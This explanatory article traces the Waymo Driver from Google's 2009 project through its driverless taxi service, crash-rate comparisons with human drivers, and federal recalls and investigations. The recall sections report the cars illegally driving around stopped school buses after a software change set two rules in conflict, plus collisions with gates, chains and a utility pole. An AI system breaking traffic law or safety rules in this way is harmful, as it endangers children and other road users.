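# The Waymo Driver: from Google's 2009 self-driving project to driverless taxis, recalls and investigations

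## 2009 to 2020: from a Google research project to a taxi with no driver

The Waymo Driver is a set of sensors, computers and software that drives a car with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, develops the system and uses it to run a taxi service. Waymo fits the system to cars from several manufacturers rather than making its own, so "Driver" refers only to the equipment and software. Google started the work in January 2009. In October 2020 the taxi service opened to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, without safety drivers (trained people in the car who can take over), and by June 2026 it covered ten US metropolitan areas.

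### The first routes

The technology is somewhat older than the project. In 2005 a Stanford University team led by the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun won a desert race for driverless vehicles with a car named Stanley. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organized the race and moved the contest to mock city streets in 2007. Stanford's next car, Junior, came second that year, according to Thrun's Stanford page, behind a car from Carnegie Mellon University. Chris Urmson, a key member of the Carnegie Mellon team, later joined the Google project too.

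Anthony Levandowski, the other founder, had built a driverless motorcycle for an earlier DARPA race. In 2008, while working at Google, he converted a Toyota Prius into a self-driving car to deliver a pizza across the San Francisco Bay Bridge for a television program. Google kept its name off the stunt because it feared liability. A few weeks after the broadcast, Google approved its own self-driving program, led by Thrun and known internally as Project Chauffeur. About a dozen engineers began with a Prius, off-the-shelf sensors and a PC, according to The Michigan Engineer's interview with one of them, *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses “prescience and patience”* (2025).

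Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, challenged the team to drive ten difficult 100-mile routes in California, each from end to end with no human intervention. Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020) dates the first completed route to December 2009 and the last to the middle of 2010. X, the Alphabet laboratory that housed the project, writes in *Waymo* that the team also set out to drive more than 100,000 miles on public roads, including Lombard Street in San Francisco and the mountain roads to Lake Tahoe.

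The public learned of this work on October 9, 2010, from the New York Times and then from a post by Thrun on Google's blog. AP's *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (2010) reported that the cars had by then covered 140,000 miles, always with a backup driver at the wheel. Carnegie Mellon (2010) reported that they had driven just over 1,000 miles with no human intervention, about the total length of the ten routes. That was remarkable in 2010, but it is weak evidence of reliability, because a team that can repeat a route until it gets a clean run may succeed with a system that still fails often. Waymo made much the same point when it released the old footage, saying that demonstrations are fun to make and that the hard part is driving safely millions of times.

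### Dropping the human driver

Google originally planned to keep a driver in the car. By the fall of 2012 its software could handle freeways, and the company considered selling it as driver assistance. It lent Lexus SUVs to employees from outside the team for their commutes. The employees drove to the freeway, merged, settled into a lane and then switched the system on. They had signed forms promising to pay attention the whole time and knew a camera was filming them.

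Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) reports that test users found their commutes much less tiring but stopped watching the road. One turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop. Two years later, John Krafcik, by then Waymo's chief executive, showed reporters videos of worse behavior. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017) reports that the videos showed users napping and putting on makeup during tests filmed in 2013. Krafcik said the company gave up on driver assistance a couple of days after the nap.

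Engineers call this the handoff problem. A person who has stopped following the traffic needs time to take over and to understand what is going on. Google cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers took five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and one from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety defects, in which some took up to 17. At highway speed, a car travels more than a quarter of a mile in 17 seconds. The commuting employees were a small sample, but Google's argument also rests on these studies. The handoff problem is also a problem for anyone who hopes to reach full automation gradually, because people trust better software sooner and so supervise it less well while the car still needs supervision. Google's second reason was that a car that needs a licensed driver is no use to people who cannot drive.

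The engineering body SAE classifies these distinctions on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises constantly, as the commuters had promised to do. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person has to take over when it signals. Level 4 requires no human driver as long as the car stays within its operating domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds and weather in which its developer lets it drive itself. Level 5 has no such limits. Dmitri Dolgov, one of Waymo's two chief executives, puts the Waymo Driver at Level 4. Systems at that level can differ greatly in what they can do, since a shuttle on one fenced road and a taxi that covers all of San Francisco may both be Level 4. Most of Waymo's progress since 2017 has been in enlarging the domain.

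On October 20, 2015, Steve Mahan rode alone in a Google self-driving car from a park to a doctor's office in Austin, Texas (Waymo, 2016). Waymo calls this the world's first fully driverless ride on public roads. The car was a Firefly, a small prototype with no steering wheel or pedals and a top speed of 25 mph. Mahan, the retired director of a center for the blind, is legally blind himself. He had ridden in a Google Prius in 2012 with a test driver and a police escort, and again in 2014 in a closed parking lot, according to Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016).

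In December 2016 Google spun the project out as a separate Alphabet company named Waymo. Levandowski had left that January and founded the self-driving truck company Otto, which Uber bought in August, as Fortune (2018) recounts. In February 2017 Waymo sued Uber, alleging that he had taken thousands of confidential files with him. The companies settled a year later for 0.34% of Uber's stock, worth about $245 million. Uber maintained that it had received no trade secrets.

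The court papers also revealed an estimate of the project's cost, over $1.1 billion from 2009 to 2015. IEEE Spectrum found the figure in an improperly redacted deposition and reported it in *Google Has Spent Over $1.1 Billion on Self-Driving Tech*. According to 9to5Google, Uber's lawyer cited the figure in a question, calling it the cost estimate for one of the disputed trade secrets. The estimate was therefore prepared for litigation, and Google had never published its own figure to compare it with.

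In October 2017, Waymo began driving Chrysler minivans with nobody in the driver's seat around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and it announced this in November (Waymo, 2017). Its paid service, Waymo One, followed in December 2018. Waymo describes that launch as the world's first commercial autonomous ride-hailing service, which overstates its autonomy because it relied on safety drivers. On October 8, 2020, ten years after the team finished its tenth route, the company opened rides without safety drivers to the general public in part of metropolitan Phoenix. It had a long waiting list to work through before anyone with the app could order one (Waymo, 2020).

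### How the car drives

Suppose a Waymo car is driving down a residential street at 25 mph, or about 11 meters per second. A delivery van is stopped at the curb ahead, and a woman is about to step out from behind it.

Before the trip, Waymo had already made a detailed map of the streets it serves, which the software uses as another input alongside the sensors. The map doesn't help with the woman, but it already shows the lanes and crossings, so the onboard computer can focus on whatever is new, such as the van.

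The car senses the scene with lidar, cameras and radar, plus microphones mainly for sirens. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures their reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points with accurate distances. Cameras add details that lidar lacks, such as the color of a traffic light or the text on a sign. Radar tracks how fast things are moving and still works in heavy rain or fog, when cameras do badly. While the van blocks the line of sight, the sensors detect little or nothing of the person behind it. When an arm and a leg emerge past the bumper, lidar returns a few points that do not belong to the van, and the camera image shows part of a person.

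In the early years, engineers wrote a separate module for each job, perhaps one to find pedestrians and another to track cars. That became unmaintainable as the system grew, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), and a few large learned models now do most of these jobs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes these models most fully. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. Its output includes a list of objects (for example, a pedestrian with a position and a direction of movement) and embeddings, which are long strings of numbers that preserve details no label would capture.

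A second model, the "world decoder", takes this output and predicts what everyone nearby will do next. The woman might keep walking, or she might notice the car and stop. The car behind might be following too closely. Slides by Waymo's Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, compare the architecture of such prediction models to that of a large language model, since a motion model continues a traffic scene much as a language model continues a text. The slides also report that, as with language models, performance improves with model size, data and the amount of computing used when the model runs.

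The decoder then generates a path for the car itself. To explain what makes one path better than another, Dolgov points to an equation from his doctoral thesis that reappears in recent Waymo papers, the state-action value function of reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). In its usual form it reads:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the present situation, a is the action the car takes now, and each r is the reward at a later step, assuming the car follows its usual strategy after that first action. E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Holding speed scores very low, because in some of the likely futures the car hits the woman. Braking delays the car by a few seconds. Swerving into the other lane might be good or disastrous, depending on what is coming.

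A separate validation layer checks the chosen path against physical limits and traffic law before the car acts on it, and blocks the path if it risks a collision. Waymo uses the same argument to support this layer and to oppose "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands and nobody can easily tell why it acted as it did. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). The design is sensible, but Waymo describes the checking layer as AI-based too, and neither of its posts gives figures for how often the layer blocks a path or fails to block one it should have.

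Waymo has used Google's Gemini to train a large vision-language model, which interprets images with the help of general knowledge. The model is too slow for split-second control and plays no part in braking. It is used in unusual situations that allow more time for a decision. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire and the lane beside it is clear, the geometry alone would allow the car to drive past, but this model can identify the fire as a reason to turn around.

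The full-size versions of all these models are too big to run in a car. Waymo trains them as "teachers" and then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behavior, which are used to drive the car.

After the trip, the scene with the van becomes test material. Another model, the Critic, searches the driving logs for poor behavior, such as late braking. Engineers can then rebuild the event in simulation and vary it, so that the woman runs, or it is dark and raining. Waymo uses closed-loop simulation, in which other road users react to the car, because in a simple replay the woman would keep walking whatever the car did. Since February 2026 Waymo has also had a scene generator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces matching camera and lidar data for events the fleet has never encountered, such as the tornado and the elephant shown in Waymo (2026). It is still unclear how well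 success with generated pedestrians carries over to real ones, and Waymo maintains that no amount of simulation replaces miles driven with nobody at the wheel.

The sixth generation of the hardware, which Waymo (2024) presented two years before it reached the general public, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with a range of up to 500 meters. The fifth had 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Electrek. Sharper 17-megapixel cameras allow the reduction, according to Waymo (2026), and it is largely meant to cut costs. The new system also cleans its sensors better and has radar software that handles snow better, so that the operating domain can extend to cities with harsh winters. It went first into the Ojai, an electric van. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reported that the van was open to everyone in San Francisco, Phoenix and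 Los Angeles in August 2026.

### Remote assistance and the word "driverless"

When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to human agents outside the car, who see the request on a screen and answer it. This remote assistance attracted little attention for years. Then, on February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies asking about it. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of the agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

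Waymo said in a written answer dated February 17 that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, half in Arizona and Michigan and half in two Philippine cities (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). They do not watch the cars continuously. Each request goes to an available agent certified for that type of question. Questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle. The agent answers within seconds, and the car remains in control in the meantime. The software usually resolves the question before the agent replies, and it can also reject the agent's advice. In one case Waymo described, an agent suggested a route and the car waited until a cyclist had passed.

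So remote assistance would not help the woman behind the van, and Waymo does not design it for such emergencies. A signal from the Philippines typically takes 250 milliseconds one way. The car in the example moves almost three meters in that time, and the agent still has to read the question. The closest thing to remote driving is a tool that a US agent could use to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

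Critics think all this makes "driverless" misleading. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) argues that cars which often need human guidance are less autonomous than their makers claim, and objects that Waymo's overseas agents need only a local driver's license. It also raises concerns about delays in the connection. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, goes further, writing in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that all robotaxis have remote drivers. He argues that what matters is whether the car and its remote helpers are acceptably safe together.

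Waymo replied in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents give information when the software requests it and never drive, and that 70 of them serve a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The company is right that the agents aren't driving, since one person cannot steer 43 cars. The worry about delay is also weaker than it looks, because the research that Markey's office cites, which found a lag of 300 milliseconds dangerous, was about people driving by remote control.

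Koopman's point still holds. An agent who never steers can cause a violation by giving a wrong answer that the software accepts, and federal investigators found that this had happened with a Waymo car at a stopped school bus. The staffing figures don't show that help is rare, either. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was then providing about 400,000 rides a week. Agents could therefore spend an average of up to 106 seconds on each ride, enough for several exchanges of a few seconds each, though the true figure could be far lower. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen, but it declined to give Markey the rate, calling it a trade secret. The other six companies also withheld theirs.

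## 2020 to 2026: growth of the service and its crash record against human drivers

Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November. Austin followed in March 2025 and Atlanta in June 2025, with bookings in both cities made through Uber's app. In 2026 Waymo added Miami, Nashville, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, then Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities on September 2. A day earlier Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas, but the same post includes Bloomberg fleet estimates for eleven older markets, which with the three new ones makes 14. In one week of October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five existing service areas, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo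 adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, up from 3,000 in February, and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. The October figure and the target come from unnamed people who spoke to Semafor, as relayed by Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The best recent count of rides covers only California. State data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, show 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. In February, Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week across all states.

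### From simulated collisions to counted ones

Waymo's first detailed crash record, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), covers 6.1 million miles that its cars drove in 2019 with safety drivers. A safety driver who takes over may prevent a collision, so Waymo simulated what the car would have done alone and added the simulated collisions to the real ones. Including only 65,000 driverless miles, the total was 47 contacts with other road users, according to *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*. The 2020 paper doesn't compare this record with serious crashes among human drivers. Six million miles is enough to reveal a fairly large difference in minor collisions, but severe ones are too rare for a useful comparison.

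Simulation became unnecessary once Waymo had enough rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the car, with or without passengers. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million of these miles through October 2023. It found 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. A follow-up study at 56.7 million miles had enough crashes to sort them into eleven types. Jang (2026) reports in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that the follow-up found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

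Waymo now updates these comparisons on its public Safety Impact Hub, which covers 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The most common complaint about this evidence is that Waymo employees wrote the Kusano papers and run the Hub. Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that critics want more independent evaluation. Waymo publishes its mileage and the federal report number of every crash it counts, so outsiders can redo the calculation and dispute individual cases, but they have to trust Waymo's mileage figures.

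### How the comparison works

Data on Waymo's crashes comes from reports the company must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, a 2021 order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Waymo uses police records and state estimates of miles driven in the same counties to calculate a human benchmark, the rate at which human-driven vehicles crash in the areas where its own cars drive.

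The Waymo and human figures are both crashed-vehicle rates, meaning the number of vehicles involved in crashes of a given kind divided by miles driven. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. The second figure is the one comparable to Waymo's, because when a Waymo car and a human-driven car collide, Waymo's total includes only its own car's miles. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

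Waymo also weights the benchmark by location. If a tenth of its miles in a city are in one dense neighborhood, the human crash rate there gets a tenth of the weight in the city's benchmark. Waymo added this adjustment in October 2024 (Waymo, 2025). It does not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

The comparison leaves out some crashes on both sides. Police records don't list vehicles that made no contact, so Waymo omits crashes in which its car had no contact, even if the car may have contributed. It also omits cars parked in valid spaces. The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has few freeway miles so far. But in the cities that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crash involvements were on freeways and interstates, and the Hub provides no evidence about how Waymo would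 compare there.

### Serious injuries and all injuries

In the Hub, a serious-injury crash is one in which police recorded that someone, inside or outside the Waymo car, was killed or suffered an incapacitating injury. At the benchmark rate, 271.3 million miles would have produced about 58 such crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer, which leaves 3:

1 − 3/58 ≈ 0.95

A count of 3 against an expected 58 is a 95% reduction. Although 3 is a small number, its 95% confidence interval runs only from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. More than half of the expected 58 come from San Francisco, where the benchmark is four times that of Phoenix.

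Missing cases are a bigger worry than chance. Waymo requests a police report for each potentially serious crash and marks the severity as unknown if the report hasn't arrived by publication. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which covers crashes through March, implies 3 serious crashes against about 50 expected. The next three months added about 8 expected crashes but no observed ones. A gap like that is quite likely at such a low rate, but police reports are also most likely to be missing for the newest crashes. Even if ten serious crashes were missing, the total would be 13 against 58 expected, a reduction of 78%.

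For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo's rate is 0.67 per million miles and the benchmark 3.77, a reduction of 82%. This benchmark includes a correction. NHTSA estimates that people never report 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo must report every injury that anyone alleges. Police records therefore contain only 68% of the human crashes, and Waymo scales them up to match. Without the correction the result is:

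3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56, and 1 − 0.67/2.56 ≈ 0.74

So the reduction falls from 82% to about 74%. Some correction is clearly right, but 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may differ in San Francisco or Phoenix. The serious-injury and airbag figures do not include this correction.

Waymo's rate was lower in the 2023 study, at 0.41, but this doesn't show that its cars have become worse, because in October 2024 Waymo began counting injuries of unknown severity, which raised the figure. In June 2025 it stopped showing police-reported crashes of all severities on the Hub, although they remain in its downloads. Waymo's advantage had been smaller for these crashes, at 55% in the 2023 data. Waymo explains that California's police records miss many crashes that only damage property.

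### Which crashes the cars avoid

The Hub's breakdown of injury crashes by type is more informative than the total:

| Type of injury crash | At the human benchmark rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
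| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary (after an earlier crash) | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Drivers usually cause their own single-vehicle crashes, and Waymo has almost eliminated these. Its record is weakest on front-to-rear crashes, which it has reduced by 48% and which make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes. This category includes both hitting the car ahead and being hit from behind, and a driver has much more control over the first.

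Two analyses separate rear-end crashes in which the driverless car hit another vehicle from those in which it was hit. In the IIHS study, described below, Waymo cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often. The 40% figure is based on 13 crashes and is compatible with no difference. Jang looked at all companies' driverless cars and found about 12 rear-end crashes in which the driverless car hit another vehicle for every 100 in which it was hit. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. These figures don't show that the drivers behind were always at fault, because a car that brakes abruptly gets hit more often. Jang considers this possibility and finds no sign of it in how the cars were moving at impact, though that is only indirect evidence.

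### Empty cars

Waymo cars are empty between rides, so a crash then cannot injure an occupant, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard. Jang calculated that 28% of the more severe driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. The share was 44% for driverless cars carrying passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between the driverless and human shares.

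Waymo argues that empty cars don't explain the drop in injuries, because crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also down 82%, and an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is sitting behind it. This is a good argument, and the pedestrian figures support it, since a pedestrian is no safer being hit by an empty car.

Another version of the objection is that a passenger's trip also causes the empty miles before it. If half of Waymo's miles are empty, dividing all its injury crashes by occupied miles alone doubles the rate to 1.34 per million. That is still 64% below the benchmark, and the comparison is harsh on Waymo because human taxis also drive empty.

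### Studies with other data and other authors

The reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, used liability claims instead of crash reports. Claims are a rough measure of fault, since an insurer generally pays when its own client caused the damage. Waymo announced the results for 25.3 million driverless miles in *New Swiss Re study* (2024). The nine property damage claims were 88% below a benchmark that Swiss Re matched to the same zip codes, and the two bodily injury claims were 92% below it. The study leaves out many crashes that other drivers caused, which makes it a useful complement to the Hub. Waymo researchers co-wrote it, however, so it is not independent of the company.

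The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, and Streetsblog USA (2026) called it a "way too low" bar. Swiss Re's study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have more safety equipment, and the reductions were still 86% and 90%. That comparison still included drunk drivers. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles they drive, and nobody records that. Professional drivers might be a fairer standard for a taxi, but the data are limited. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Uber drivers in San Francisco with only about a million driverless Waymo miles.

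The average driver is the right benchmark for whether replacing today's driving with Waymo's would reduce injuries, but a comparison with that benchmark doesn't show that a careful, sober driver would be safer riding in a Waymo.

The most important outside check is from IIHS, a research group funded by auto insurers. IIHS paid for the study itself, and its researchers published it as a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation off, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. This left 736 incidents, from several companies.

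Instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report, the three researchers read each company's description of its crashes. They asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about the same event in an ordinary car. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, and kept the maybes so as not to flatter the companies. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so they could calculate a rate for Waymo alone. It had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, four-fifths of them driven in 2024:

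64/50 ≈ 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers

This is 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common. The study found no improvement for cyclists, but that result was based on three crashes.

Judging a crash from a description is subjective, and the company involved writes the description. Jang reports that a language model reading such descriptions recognized only 7 of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. But to overturn the result, the IIHS team would have had to mistakenly dismiss 139 of the roughly 203 police-reportable crashes that Waymo would have had at the human rate. The study's judgments and funding were independent of Waymo, but its mileage data again came from the company, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier co-written a checklist for studies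 of this kind with Waymo researchers.

The results vary widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, with just two crashes. The Hub shows a much larger reduction in San Francisco, 90%, but for injury crashes. The difference is partly because the 35% covers all police-reportable crashes, many of which hurt nobody. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was 76% lower.

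The two human benchmarks for San Francisco also differ greatly, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles from the Hub and 1.27 from IIHS. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since IIHS averaged the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is better suited to the question, but its result in San Francisco depends heavily on the weighting. Even against the IIHS benchmark, the Hub's Waymo rate of 0.67 is still 47% lower, though this comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts every alleged injury for Waymo and only police-reported ones for human drivers.

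David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). He added that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. The researchers think that reading every crash description will become unsustainable as fleets grow, and they want NHTSA to require all companies to report their mileage.

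### Deaths

In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of vehicles stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the other cars died. The Hub counts this crash even though the Waymo did nothing wrong, because its rules ignore fault. Another person died in a crash involving a Waymo in August 2026, after the period the Hub's data cover.

Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figures but doesn't publish a separate rate for them, saying that it has driven too few miles. For a rough comparison, IIHS data show that human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have about six in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in one fatal crash over that distance, the confidence interval for the reduction would run from 7% to more than 99%. With two, the interval would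 include no reduction, even if someone else had entirely caused the second crash.

The figure of six is uncertain because about a fifth of the human crashes in the IIHS data were on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, where deaths are more likely, and none of Waymo's crashes were. The right benchmark for Waymo's slower streets could well be lower, in which case Waymo would need even more miles to show a difference.

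The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely but doesn't establish its size. Deaths are concentrated in certain kinds of crashes, especially at high speed, and a system could avoid most serious injuries while doing less well in those crashes. Waymo has tried to compensate for the shortage of miles by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in place of one driver at a time. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those results are encouraging for crashes that people cause, but reconstructions of human crashes can't include any new kind that the software might cause.

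## 2023 to 2026: software recalls, federal investigations and the California freeway ban

Faults peculiar to the software are easier to find in Waymo's recalls than in its crash statistics. A recall is a company's formal notice to NHTSA that its vehicles have a safety defect, together with a plan to repair it. An ordinary carmaker then writes to owners and asks them to visit a dealer. Waymo owns all its cars and repairs them by installing new software, so nobody has to bring a car in. In four of its six recalls from February 2024 to June 2026, Waymo had finished the repair before it filed the notice:

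| Filed | Problem | Vehicles | Repair |
|---|---|---:|---|
| February 16, 2024 | Towed vehicles | 444 | Finished January 12, 2024 |
| June 10, 2024 | Utility poles | 672 | Finished June 6, 2024 |
| May 12, 2025 | Gates and chains | 1,212 | Finished December 26, 2024 |
| December 10, 2025 | School buses | 3,067 | Finished November 17, 2025 |
| May 6, 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | Interim limits from April 20, 2026 |
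| June 17, 2026 | Freeway construction | 3,871 | Finished June 29, 2026 |

The vehicle counts are large because the cars share software, not because that many cars misbehaved.

A recall has legal force even when the repair is already in place. In its letter acknowledging the gates recall, NHTSA reminded Waymo that the law bans the sale of vehicles with an unrepaired defect and that the company had to file eight quarterly progress reports. In a recall notice, the company also commits publicly to a description of the fault and a repair date, both of which NHTSA can later check.

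NHTSA usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which its defects office collects similar incidents and sends the company written questions. It can then close the case, move to a deeper engineering analysis or press for a recall. If the problem seems to continue after a recall, the agency can open a recall query to find out whether the repair worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ26001-01* (2026), for example, concerns General Motors engines that allegedly failed after their recall repair. A query can lead to a second recall, but opening one doesn't mean the agency has found that the repair failed.

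### The towed pickup, the gates and the chains

Waymo's first recall followed two collisions in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

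Both cars were moving only slightly faster than the pickup, and nobody was hurt. Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). That is probably true, but cars with the same software will tend to misjudge the same scene until somebody changes the software, so a second collision within minutes is less of a coincidence than it would be with two human drivers. Waymo began installing a software repair nine days after the collisions.

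In May 2024 NHTSA opened a broader evaluation, described in its *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024). The evaluation covered 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. Waymo cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles, and some had driven in opposing lanes or entered construction zones. According to Insurance Journal (2025), NHTSA said several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

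The resulting recall, a year later, covered only the gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo knew of 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none with injuries. It blamed both the software's detection of these objects and its response to them, but gave no details. Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA began its inquiry. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo claimed that the new software had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. NHTSA closed the evaluation in July 2025.

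### The utility pole

On May 21, 2024, eight days after NHTSA opened that evaluation, an empty Waymo car on its way to pick up a passenger hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Nobody was hurt, and Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* gives the car's speed as 8 mph.

The car had detected the pole. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company explained that a collision like this required four conditions at once:

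- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception software had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score in the notice. Presumably it estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, so that the car stops for a wall but not for a plastic bag. On most streets a wrong score for a pole would have no effect, because the pole stands behind a mapped curb that the car does not plan a path across. The map showed no such curb in the alley, so avoiding the pole depended on the score.

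Phil Koopman, who criticized Waymo's account of remote assistance, guessed in *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. If so, test drives through many alleys might not have revealed the fault unless the car had to stop beside a pole.

According to The Robot Report, Waymo's software update corrected the low score. Waymo also added hard edges beside poles to its map. Since the collision required all four conditions, either change would have prevented it.

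### School buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that was letting children off, and a video of it reached the news. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached from a side street on the bus's right and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and down its left side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17. It had only this incident on file, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had probably been others.

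In a November 2025 letter, the Austin school district said Waymo cars had illegally passed its school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, about 1.5 times a week. All 519 of the city's school buses carry cameras that record illegal passing, according to School Transportation News (2026).

Waymo traced the behavior to a conflict between two rules. Its cars are supposed to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, but also to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to make room. The rule against blocking was older but had not caused this behavior before the change, according to Waymo's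 *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The repair gives priority to staying stopped. Waymo installed it between November 5 and 17 and announced the recall on December 5. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were riding the buses. Waymo refused, saying the repair was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

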